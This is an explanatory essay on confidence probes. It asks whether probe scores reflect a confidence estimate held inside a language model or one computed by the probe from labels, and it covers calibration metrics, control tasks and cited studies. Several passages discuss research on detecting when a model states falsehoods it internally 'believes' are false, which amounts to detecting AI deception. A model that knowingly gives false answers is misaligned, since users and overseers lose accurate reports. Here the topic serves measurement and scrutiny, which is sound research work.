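# Whether a probe's confidence score is read from a language model or computed by the probe

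## What does a confidence probe do, and what is in dispute?

A confidence probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate how likely the model's answer to a question is to be correct. Researchers train the probe on questions whose answers have been marked right or wrong, and they leave the language model unchanged, or "frozen". Probes often produce better confidence scores than the model's verbal confidence, which is the number or phrase it gives when asked how sure it is. One explanation is that the activations already contain an estimate of the model's reliability that its verbal confidence doesn't reflect. Another is that no such estimate exists in the model, and the probe has learned from the marked examples to compute one from other information in the activations.

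### Building a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises every token's list based on the tokens before it. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last layer's list at the final position. A hidden state, written h, is the list at one layer and one token position. The open model OPT-6.7b has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a question of 20 tokens produces 640 hidden states. People can't interpret these lists by looking at them, so researchers use a classifier.

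Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, put each question to the model 32 times, preceded by five worked examples so that the answers come out in the right format. A program marks an answer correct if it contains the right string. For the question "What is the common name of Sciurus carolinensis?", that string is the name of a squirrel. If 15 of the 32 answers are marked correct, the question's correctness label is 15/32, or about 0.47. The researchers also save the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the question. They do this for between 2,048 and 8,192 questions, depending on the dataset, and set aside a fifth of the hidden states and their labels for testing.

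The probe itself is one line of arithmetic:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w·h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own weight and adds up the products, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total w·h + b to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 0.85 gives about 0.70. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them to reduce the mismatch between p and the labels. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it fits 4,097 values, which are the 4,096 weights and b. The researchers then judge the finished probe only by its results on the questions they set aside.

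The labels in this procedure come from an answer key. The model supplies activations and answers, but no judgement about which answers are good.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) finds w in an even simpler way. It averages the hidden states for the questions the model went on to answer correctly, does the same for those it got wrong, and takes the difference between the two averages as the direction w. A new question's score is its position along that direction. This takes under three minutes on an ordinary processor once the activations have been collected, and 160 marked questions were enough for robust performance. The scores rank questions but are not probabilities, so getting a probability such as 0.7 would require a further conversion step.

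Researchers also choose which token and layer the probe reads from. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read at the last token of the question, before the model starts its answer. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, finds that readings taken after the answer are better calibrated than those taken before it through most of the network, with the best layers in the middle (typically 16 to 24). Earlier studies that Kale reviews found that a probe could also predict correctness from the hidden states at intermediate stages of answering.

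For models that write out their reasoning first, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, apply the probe at the last token, after the reasoning. They also prompt the model to express its uncertainty in words before it gives its verdict, and say they do this so that the probe can draw on those words. The score from a probe at that position may partly reflect what the model has just written.

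A nonlinear probe puts one or more layers between the hidden state and the score. It multiplies h by a matrix of weights, sets every negative result to zero, and repeats this for any further layers before the final sum. This lets it respond to combinations of features. Given a feature for a famous name and another for an obscure topic, it can produce a high score when exactly one is present and a low score otherwise. A linear probe cannot do this from those two features alone, because it can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each. The drawback is that a nonlinear probe can learn much more from its training labels than a linear one can. With hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units on a 4,096-number hidden state, it has about 1.1 million adjustable values.

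### Measuring how good the scores are

Four terms recur in this literature.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Among answers with score p, a share p is correct | Of 100 answers scored 0.7, 70 are correct |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Sort answers into bins by score; in each bin take the gap between the average score and the share correct; average the gaps, weighted by bin size | 100 answers scored 0.9 with 80 correct (gap 0.1) and 100 scored 0.6 with 60 correct (gap 0) give an ECE of 0.05 |
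| Brier score | The average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one | A score of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong |
| AUROC | The chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one | Correct answers at 0.9 and 0.6, wrong ones at 0.7 and 0.2: three of the four pairs are in the right order, so 0.75 |

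Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score. For AUROC, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Radharapu and colleagues point out a known weakness of ECE, that it shifts with the size of the bins, so they prefer the Kuiper statistic. To calculate it, they take the answers in order of score and keep a running total of outcome minus score, weighted in their version towards the confident end. The statistic is the difference between the highest and lowest points of that total.

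AUROC measures discrimination, not calibration. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and a probe assigns 0.6 to every answer, the ECE is zero and the AUROC is 0.5. Dividing all of an excellent probe's scores by ten ruins its calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged. The Brier score depends on both discrimination and calibration, and a probe that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25 on it.

The best Brier score a probe can get also depends on the label. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the correctness of one particular answer from the chance that the model, sampled repeatedly, gets the question right. If that chance is 0.7, a probe that reads the question and outputs 0.7 has estimated it perfectly. Scored against single answers, the probe still gets an average Brier penalty of 0.21, because each answer is either right or wrong and the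 variance of those outcomes is 0.21. Yang and colleagues prove that the penalty against single answers exceeds the penalty against the chance by exactly this variance. Two papers can therefore report quite different Brier scores for equally good probes if one trains and tests on single answers and the other on averages over many.

### From image classifiers to confidence scores

The method comes from work on image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers of a trained network, without letting the classifiers influence the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block.

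That result seems odd at first because a layer computes its output from the layer before, so it can't hold more information about the picture than the earlier one did. Alain and Bengio concluded that a probe measures how conveniently the information is arranged, more than whether it is there. For example, the raw bytes of a photograph of a lion contain the information needed to recognize the lion, but a person reading the bytes couldn't do it quickly.

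In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used the idea to study whether a model can tell what it knows. They added an output to a language model and trained that output to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer. The labels came from 30 sampled answers per trivia question. On new questions from the same trivia set, the largest model (52 billion parameters) reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151, and was very well calibrated.

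The scores were much less reliable on other kinds of task. A model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems well (AUROC 0.928), but its probabilities were mediocre (Brier score 0.194). Adding arithmetic to the training data improved the Brier score to 0.042. Both the ranking and the probabilities were poor on a test of completing passages from stories.

Kadavath and colleagues trained the entire network along with the new output, so their method was not strictly a probe. The training may have created the signal they measured. Later work rules this out by freezing the model.

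The most suggestive finding in "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" concerns a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The model's P(IK), its estimated probability that it knows the answer, was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although training had used only questions without accompanying text. The score therefore depends on more than the wording of the question. This doesn't establish self-knowledge, because a trained output that responded to the presence of relevant text would behave the same way.

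Kadavath and colleagues concede in a footnote that the model might be learning how hard questions are in general rather than whether it can answer them itself. To check, they took two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A could answer and 0.408 on those that only B could answer; model B showed a similar gap in the opposite direction. So some of the signal is specific to the model, though the gap of about six points is small, as they acknowledge.

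A year later, Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a nonlinear classifier on a language model's hidden states without changing the model itself. The classifier had the three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units described above. Their labels recorded whether statements were true, not whether answers to questions were correct. The dataset had 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, most of which they had written themselves. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. The same classifier was 54% accurate when trained on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, and so was OPT-6.7b when they asked it directly with a few examples.

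Azaria and Mitchell argued that testing on an unseen topic forces the classifier to extract the model's "internal belief". This is a good precaution, but it does less than they hoped. Their training sentences were all affirmative, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann showed the classifier fails on negated ones. If the classifier were extracting the model's belief about whether Oranjestad is a city in Aruba, it should still work when "not" is added to the sentence.

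Recent probes do well by the usual measures. Kale tested five open models on factual recall, logic and mathematics, and compared the best-performing layer's linear probe with the models' verbal confidence. The probe's ECE was lower in every domain, by as much as 0.20 on logic questions when confidence was measured before the answer, and its AUROC was higher by 0.05 to 0.15. Radharapu and colleagues tested models that judge which of two responses is better. On the benchmark where a judgement is objectively right or wrong, their probes had an ECE of 0.018 to 0.075 across six models, compared with 0.074 to 0.213 for verbal confidence.

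On RewardBench, an easier benchmark that the probes had not trained on, the same models' verbal confidence was better calibrated than the probes' scores. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a probe trained on trivia also worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

### Thermometers and craftspeople

In these comparisons, the probe is trained on labeled examples, while the model's verbal estimate is obtained by prompting alone. It is therefore unclear how much of the probe's success comes from the hidden states and how much from its training.

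Alain and Bengio suggested thinking of probes as "thermometers used to measure the temperature simultaneously at many different locations". If the comparison holds, a confidence probe that outputs 0.7 has detected something like 0.7 already present in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) quoted the thermometer line in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, but disagreed with it. They had seen part-of-speech probes learn even randomly assigned labels, and wrote that probes are better thought of as "craftspeople", whose results depend on their own abilities as well as on the materials they get.

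They argue that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input completely. The argument extends fairly easily to confidence. When a model always gives the same answer to the same question, the wording of the question determines whether the answer will be right. A hidden state that preserved the full wording would therefore contain everything a powerful enough probe needs to predict correctness, even if the network had never computed anything resembling confidence. The argument shows only what is possible, because real probes are far less powerful than this and real hidden states lose information.

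Alain and Bengio tested probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits before they had trained the network, while its layers still had random weights. The probes' error fell from 8% at one end of the network to 2% at the other. The network had learned nothing about digits. Its random layers had rearranged the pixels in a useful way, and the probes learned from the labels how to tell the digits apart.

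Neither image leaves room for everything that could be going on inside a confidence probe. Three cases need telling apart.

(a) The probe reads a confidence variable that the model has already computed. While processing the question, the model computes a single quantity that rises and falls with its chance of being right, and fitting the probe's weights locates that quantity.

(b) For purposes other than estimating confidence, the network's hidden state represents the topic, how familiar the names are, and perhaps how difficult the question is. The probe learns from the correctness labels how to combine these features into a probability.

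(c) The probe has memorised associations between inputs and labels in its training set, for example that certain names or phrases went with wrong answers.

A toy calculation shows how hard it is to tell (a) from (b) by looking at scores. Suppose a hidden state stores familiarity (0.9) along one direction and difficulty (0.4) along another, perpendicular direction. Fitting a probe to the labels gives weights of 3 and −2 and a constant of −1. The sum is 2.7 − 0.8 − 1 = 0.9, and the score is 0.71. Now suppose instead that the network had already computed three times familiarity minus twice difficulty and stored the result, 1.9, along a third direction. A probe with a weight of 1 on that direction and the same constant also gets a sum of 0.9 and a score of 0.71. The two probes give the same score on every question, so their calibration, Brier score and AUROC are identical. They differ in whether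 the network or the fitting procedure determined how to weigh familiarity against difficulty, and no measure in the table above can detect that difference.

Testing on held-out questions rules out the version of (c) in which the probe has merely stored whole questions, but it offers less protection against memorised parts. If the same people, places or sentence patterns appear in both the training and test data, what the probe has stored about them will also help it on the test. Holding out an entire topic, as Azaria and Mitchell did, is stricter, though the statements in all six of their topics were still affirmative.

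A single probe might also combine the two, reading a real confidence signal for questions about well-known people and relying on the topic for the rest. Its average scores would not distinguish these cases.

Much of the literature treats it as settled that a probe's confidence score is read from the model. Teplica and colleagues use their probe as a proxy for the model's own P(IK). Kale describes the gap between probe and verbal confidence as information that the model has but does not fully express. They may be right, but a probe's good evaluation results alone do not prove it.

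For some purposes, it hardly matters whether a confidence score is read from the model or computed by the probe. A company that wants to send doubtful answers to a human reviewer needs scores that are reliable on its own traffic, and a probe that computes the score itself can provide them. The distinction matters a great deal for claims about the model. A doctor can estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack from a blood sample, using tables built from thousands of earlier patients, but the blood does not contain an estimate of the risk. If confidence probes work like that, a low score on a fluent wrong answer is evidence about the question and the model's record on similar ones, but not evidence that the model "knew" the answer was wrong and gave it anyway.

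Under (a) it would be such evidence, and there would be a definite quantity inside the network that further training might teach the model to report. Azaria and Mitchell proposed a system that flags a statement when the classifier detects that the model "believes" it to be false. Such a flag could help readers under (a) or (b), but its wording would be accurate only under (a). Under (c) the flag would become unreliable once users asked about names and phrasings missing from the training set.

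## Does good calibration show that the model holds the confidence?

A probe is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are correct. Fitting the probe to answers marked correct or incorrect produces much of this agreement by itself, even if the features have nothing to do with confidence, so good calibration does not show that the probe is reading the score from the model.

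### What the fitting guarantees

Most confidence probes are logistic regressions, the formula p = σ(w·h + b) with weights chosen to minimise a loss. The usual loss for one answer is −log p if it is correct and −log(1 − p) if it is wrong. As b increases, that loss changes at the rate p − y, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At the best value of b, these rates cancel out over the training set:

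Σ(p − y) = 0

The scores therefore add up to the number of correct answers, so the average score equals the share correct. This argument doesn't depend on the hidden state h, so the result holds just as well if h is instead the number of letters in the question or the output of a random number generator.

Calibration requires agreement at every score, not just on average, but even a probe with no information about which answers are right can meet that requirement. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. A probe trained on pure noise can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. With enough data, its weights end up close to zero, which leaves the constant score of 0.6 described earlier. That score has an ECE of 0, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.24.

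Suppose the probe now has a single feature, which is 1 if the question names a famous person or place and 0 if it names an obscure one. There are 500 questions of each kind, and the model gets 90% of the famous ones and 30% of the obscure ones right. The cancelling argument also applies to the feature's weight, so the errors must sum to zero among the famous questions alone. The fitted weight is about 3.04 and the constant is about −0.85, which gives a score of 0.9 for famous names and 0.3 for obscure ones. The ECE is again 0, but the AUROC is now 0.81 and the Brier score is 0.15.

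This is a good confidence probe by the usual standards, but it can work without the model holding a confidence variable. The model only needs to hold some information about whether a name is famous. The fitting procedure used the answer key to map "famous" to 0.9.

### Separating the scale from the ranking

The Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

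Reliability and resolution are calculated by grouping the answers by score. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's score and its share of correct answers, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's share of correct answers and the overall share, so higher is better. Both averages weight the groups by size. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall share of correct answers, so it is the same for every probe tested on the same answers.

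The table applies this to the 1,000 invented answers, adding an overconfident source that outputs 0.99 for famous names and 0.8 for obscure ones.

| Scores | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for everything | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 famous, 0.3 obscure | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 famous, 0.8 obscure | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

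The overconfident source has a worse Brier score than the constant 0.6, although it ranks the answers as well as the good probe does. Anyone with the answer key can correct its scores by looking up how often the answers with each score were right, then replacing 0.99 with 0.9 and 0.8 with 0.3. Two standard methods for doing this with real scores are Platt scaling, which fits a slope and a constant, and isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never falls. Neither reverses the order of two answers, so the AUROC can change only through new ties.

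The labels can therefore supply the probability scale, but resolution requires information in the hidden states that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. If two answers have identical hidden states, a probe must give them the same score, however many labels it has trained on. High resolution shows that the hidden states contain something relevant to correctness, but this could be the fame of the answer's subject just as well as the model's confidence.

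### Giving stated confidence the same labels

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, provide the numbers to apply this to a real probe. They tested two open models that reason in writing before they answer, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model ended its response with an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state after the reasoning and just before the answer. They trained it on answers to about 10,000 questions from the TriviaQA dataset and tested it on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions and 1,000 from each of three other factual datasets, with ten answers per question. Another language model graded the answers, and a human audit of 200 cases found one grading error.

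The results for Qwen are below. "Rescaled" is the model's stated confidence after isotonic regression on TriviaQA.

| Dataset (share correct) | ECE, stated | ECE, rescaled | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (73%) | 0.178 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions (27%) | 0.529 | 0.267 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open (44%) | 0.436 | 0.245 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
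| SimpleQA-Verified (7%) | 0.661 | 0.310 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.704 |

On TriviaQA, the probe's calibration error is about a twelfth of that of stated confidence, but the difference disappears when stated confidence is also adjusted using labels. Even a logistic regression without access to hidden states had an ECE of only 0.042 on TriviaQA, using only surface features (the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the stated score and the probability of the answer's tokens). Labels can therefore produce good calibration on the kind of question used for training, whatever the source of the score.

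The probe still ranks answers better after stated confidence is rescaled. On TriviaQA, the rescaled confidence has lower resolution than the probe, which gives it a Brier score of 0.128 compared with the probe's 0.081. The hidden states evidently contain information about correctness that the stated number doesn't reflect.

That information is mostly about questions rather than answers. For questions that Qwen sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, Xi and colleagues measured how well the probe ranked the right answers above the wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.743, compared with 0.948 over all answers. Using the probe to pick the best of 32 answers gave 77.8% accuracy, and taking the most common answer gave 77.1%. However, at least one of the 32 was right for 87.9% of questions. An estimate of each question's difficulty would produce a similar pattern, although difficulty may not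 explain all of it.

The Brier split also shows that a probe can score much better than stated confidence while barely separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On SimpleQA-Verified, the probe's Brier score is 0.076 and that of stated confidence is 0.532. Nearly all of the difference comes from reliability (0.019 against 0.480), and the probe's resolution is only 0.004. A constant score equal to the 7% share correct would have had a lower, and so better, Brier score than the probe, equal to the uncertainty term of 0.061.

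Yang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with three models and seven datasets, measuring each score against the model's chance of getting the question right. For Olmo-3-7B on SimpleQA, isotonic regression cut the Brier score of stated confidence from 0.274 to 0.014, and the probe's was 0.013. For gpt-oss-20b, rescaled stated confidence beat the probe on six datasets and tied on the seventh. For Olmo, the probe did better on all seven, and on TriviaQA its Brier score was 0.110, compared with 0.184 for rescaled stated confidence. Yang and colleagues point out that fitting on labels makes stated confidence a "training-based" method, like the probe.

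### When the data change

The EntityQuestions result is the best evidence that the training labels don't fully explain the probe's calibration. The probe was trained on answers that were 73% correct and had no labels from EntityQuestions, where only 27% were correct. Its ECE there was 0.014, so its average score must have been within 0.014 of the true accuracy, which means something in the hidden states lowered its scores by the right amount. Rescaled stated confidence had an ECE of 0.267.

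The famous/obscure probe could do the same. If a new dataset has 100 famous and 900 obscure names, and the model's accuracy for each kind is unchanged, the model gets 360 of 1,000 right and the probe's average score falls from 0.6 to 0.36 without retraining. A probe stays calibrated when the mix of questions changes, as long as each feature keeps the same relationship with correctness.

It fails when that relationship changes. If the famous/obscure probe were used on mathematics problems, which rarely name anyone famous, it would score nearly all of them at 0.3 even if the model solved most of them. Xi and colleagues saw a less extreme version when they applied the TriviaQA probe to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Qwen got 94% of the scored answers right. The probe still ranked the answers well (AUROC 0.864, compared with 0.638 for stated confidence), but most of its scores were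 far too low, and its ECE was 0.398. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.045, but a model that always stated about 94% confidence would have an ECE at least as low.

They attribute the failure to the difference in accuracy between the two datasets. This can't be the whole explanation, since the probe stayed calibrated across TriviaQA and EntityQuestions, which differed more in accuracy. More likely, the features that the probe learned to weigh on trivia mean something different for mathematics.

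Scores that were too low also explain why the probes of Radharapu and colleagues were less well calibrated than stated confidence on the easier RewardBench. The probes' ECE there was between 0.067 and 0.190, compared with 0.007 to 0.078 for stated confidence. The researchers describe the low scores as a possible advantage where false confidence is harmful. That may be true for users, but the low scores are still a calibration error, caused by applying a scale learned on one set of judgements to another.

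Small choices can also affect calibration. Xi and colleagues compared 40 versions of the Qwen probe that differed in layer, activation type and regularisation strength but were practically indistinguishable on TriviaQA. On EntityQuestions, the worst of them had an ECE of 0.079, more than five times that of the version they had selected. For Ministral, a probe trained at a lower sampling temperature had an average ECE of 0.100 when only the temperature was raised, which makes answers more varied. A probe trained at the higher temperature had an ECE of 0.054.

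Pooling datasets can hide such errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) rescaled several confidence signals, taken from the outputs of two commercial models rather than from probes, on a collection of safety-related tasks. Rescaling reduced the ECE for the pooled answers, but within individual datasets it remained between 0.14 and 0.18. The noise probe shows how this happens. Its constant 0.6 is perfectly calibrated over all 1,000 answers, but 0.3 too low for the famous names and 0.3 too high for the obscure ones.

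### Answers that are wrong every time

In a separate experiment, Xi and colleagues used 1,502 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models. They trained a new probe on MMLU questions and gave Qwen each test question with the options in four orders, so that the correct option appeared once in each position. The probe's overall ECE was 0.030. The researchers then grouped the questions by whether the model's usual answer stayed the same.

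| Usual answer | Share correct | Average stated confidence | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in all orders, correct | 98.7% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Changes with the order | 42.0% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Same in all orders, wrong | 4.4% | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The probe gave higher scores to answers that were consistently wrong than to answers that depended on the order, even though the order-dependent answers were right almost ten times as often.

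Some of this apparent overconfidence comes from looking only at wrong answers, which makes any score look overconfident. The famous/obscure probe is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives 0.9 to all 50 of its wrong answers about famous names. Comparing the two lower rows is more informative, and suggests that the probe partly follows how settled the model's answer is. It must also follow something else, because it gives settled correct answers 0.91 and settled wrong ones 0.67.

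We would expect a model to have high confidence in a firm misconception, so even a probe that perfectly read an internal confidence variable would miss the error. The probe's failure to flag such errors is therefore not evidence against such a variable, but it does rule out the stronger idea that a well-calibrated probe can tell when a fluent answer is false. The probe's good overall calibration depends on firm misconceptions being fairly rare.

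### Every instrument needs a scale

A reasonable objection is that a confidence probe shouldn't be faulted for getting its scale from outside the model, because a thermometer's scale also comes from outside. People had to use ice and boiling water to mark the height of the mercury in degrees, but the water already had a temperature before they did.

The fact that calibration comes from labels is no evidence that the model lacks a confidence variable. If the network computes a quantity that rises with its chance of being right, that quantity need not be in units of probability, and labels are a sensible way to convert it. The MATH-500 result would also fit this picture, since a score converted to the wrong probabilities can still rank answers in the right order.

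However, the objection doesn't turn calibration into evidence that the model holds the confidence. A thermometer maker starts with a column of mercury and marks a scale on it. The Qwen probe starts with a hidden state of 5,120 numbers, and the labels determine all 5,120 weights as well as the constant. The labels therefore determine which quantity the probe measures as well as its scale. In the famous/obscure example, that quantity would be fame.

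The analogy suits stated confidence much better. The model itself produces the number, and Platt scaling adds only a slope and a constant. A probe would be similar if researchers found its direction without correctness labels and used the labels only to convert positions along it into probabilities. They would still need to show that the direction represented confidence rather than something associated with it, but good calibration would no longer depend on using the labels to choose the direction.

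### Training the model to state the score

Xi and colleagues also used their probe to change the model's stated confidence. They had the original model answer 15,000 TriviaQA questions 20 times each, scored the answers with the probe and replaced the stated confidence with the probe's score. In one case Qwen named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) and gave a confidence of 85%. They changed the 85 to 66 and left the wrong answer in place. Another language model checked that the wording still suited the new numbers. The researchers then trained the base version of Qwen, an earlier checkpoint of the same model, on 10,000 of the edited responses.

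The retrained model states its confidence without a probe. Its average ECE on the three other factual datasets was 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the original model and 0.522 for a version trained on the same kind of responses with the original numbers. Its average AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783, close to the probe's 0.795. Labeling all the retained answers to a question with the average of its 20 probe scores reduced the ECE further, to 0.099.

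They also tried labelling each response with the question's actual share of correct answers. This label was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.077 when estimated from ten samples, compared with 0.187 for the average probe score. Yet the model trained on it did worse on the other datasets, with an ECE of 0.227. Xi and colleagues suggest that a probe's score is easier to learn because it depends only on what the hidden state encodes, whereas the actual share also varies for reasons the hidden state doesn't reflect. They say their experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The explanation would work equally well whether the original model held a confidence variable or the probe computed its score from fame, topic and other features, since the score would come from the hidden state in either case.

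The retrained model also picks up the probe's weakness. In the multiple-choice version of the experiment, it stated an average confidence of 69% for wrong answers that it gave in every order of the options.

It is still unknown whether the original network ever computed a number like the probe's. The retrained network does compute one, because it has to output it. If researchers later found a direction for that number in the retrained network's hidden states, the confidence variable would be real but might exist only because of the retraining.

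## Could the probe have learned the task by itself?

A confidence probe can do well on new questions about a certain tennis player just by memorising that the model is often wrong about him, as in case (c). For their experiments on grammar, Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. The method is harder to apply to confidence because questions rarely repeat the way words do.

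### A random label for every word

In part-of-speech tagging, a probe reads the hidden state at a word and predicts the word's grammatical category. Hewitt and Liang used a collection of sentences with 45 such categories, including singular nouns, adjectives and past-tense verbs. They built the control task in three steps:

1. They listed every word type, meaning every distinct word, however often it occurs.
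2. They drew a category at random for each type, favouring common categories so that the mix of labels stayed about the same.
3. They gave that category to every occurrence of the word, in the training and the test sentences alike.

"Run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run", but if the draw makes it an adverb, it counts as an adverb in both. Grammar doesn't help predict such labels, so a probe has to identify the word from the hidden state and memorize the category drawn for it. The best possible accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

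Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The percentages below are for the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

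Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raises the real score by 0.1 points and the control score by 21.6. The nonlinear probe's small advantage on the real task may therefore come from a greater ability to memorise words. The linear probe can also memorise a good deal, since it gets 71.2% of the meaningless labels right.

Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also raised selectivity for tagging, presumably because a grammatical rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of separate words. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised selectivity if its strength was right. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe's input and hidden layers during training, was the most popular way to limit what probes can learn, but it didn't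 reliably make the nonlinear ones more selective.

Dropout's failure is less surprising than it looks. Researchers usually restrain a probe to close the gap between its training and test scores, but a memorised word is as useful in a new sentence as in an old one, so this kind of memorising leaves no such gap. (Whether researchers should restrict probes at all is a separate dispute, partly about information theory.)

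Selectivity can also be negative. In a second experiment, Hewitt and Liang had probes predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on. The control task randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The control was evidently no harder to learn than the real task, so selectivity depends on the control's difficulty as well as on the probe.

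### Comparison with an untrained network

Researchers can also find out what a probe contributes by training it on an untrained network, as Alain and Bengio did with handwritten digits. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's basic word vectors through layers with random weights, and a linear probe trained on the output still tagged 96.3% of words correctly. The same kind of probe tagged 96.6% correctly on ELMo's second trained layer, a gain of only 0.3 percentage points.

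On the control task, however, the linear probe's accuracy was 75.7% on the untrained network and 65.2% on ELMo's second layer. Individual words were harder to identify in the trained layer, so the probe there must have relied more on something other than word identity to reach the same accuracy on the real task.

To run the same comparison for a confidence probe, researchers would pass the questions through a copy of the model with random weights and train a probe on the copy's hidden states to predict whether the original model answers correctly. The copy has learned no facts about tennis players or any other subject, so any success would have to come from the labels and the wording of the questions.

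*Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024) ran a similar test on a model that turns structured facts into sentences and sometimes leaves a fact out. A nonlinear probe predicted the omissions from the model's hidden states. When the researchers randomized the weights in the part of the model that reads the facts, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing. They concluded that the probe's success didn't depend on word identity alone.

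This conclusion holds only if a probe can still recognise the words in the random network, and that varies. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) found that resetting all of GPT-2's weights at random lowered a linear probe's accuracy on a part-of-speech control task from 48.8% to 35.8%. In Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, which kept the trained word vectors, control accuracy was higher than in ELMo. A chance result on a fully random network may therefore mean only that the random layers have scrambled the words. Running a control task on the same network would show whether they had.

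### Why shuffled labels are not enough

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends that every probing study report a control task, which it describes as assigning random labels to inputs. This method is adequate for words, provided that each word keeps its label, but it doesn't serve its purpose when the inputs are whole questions.

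*Cosine Misleads* (2026), for example, gave each question in a visual benchmark a fixed random answer from A to D and trained a probe to predict it. No probe could average better than 25% on questions outside the training set, however much it had memorised, because nothing links a new question to its random letter. The control accuracy is therefore known in advance, and selectivity is the real accuracy minus 25 points.

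Shuffling the labels has the same problem. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to permute the training labels at random and retrain the probe, leaving the hidden states and test labels unchanged. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports a test of this kind on 13 language models, using probes that sort the evidence available to a model into three classes. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones, almost exactly a third. The researchers take the difference to show that the probes depend on meaningful labels and don't simply separate arbitrary classes.

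That is correct, but a probe that had memorised names would pass the same test. Suppose the model is wrong about one tennis player in nine questions out of ten. With real labels, a probe can learn that the model is usually wrong about him and predict the same for the next question. Shuffling spreads right and wrong labels randomly over his questions, which leaves nothing consistent to memorise, so the probe falls to chance. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the probe can memorise names.

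Hewitt and Liang themselves contrasted their control tasks with earlier experiments that gave each example its own random label. Those experiments show whether a network can fit pure noise.

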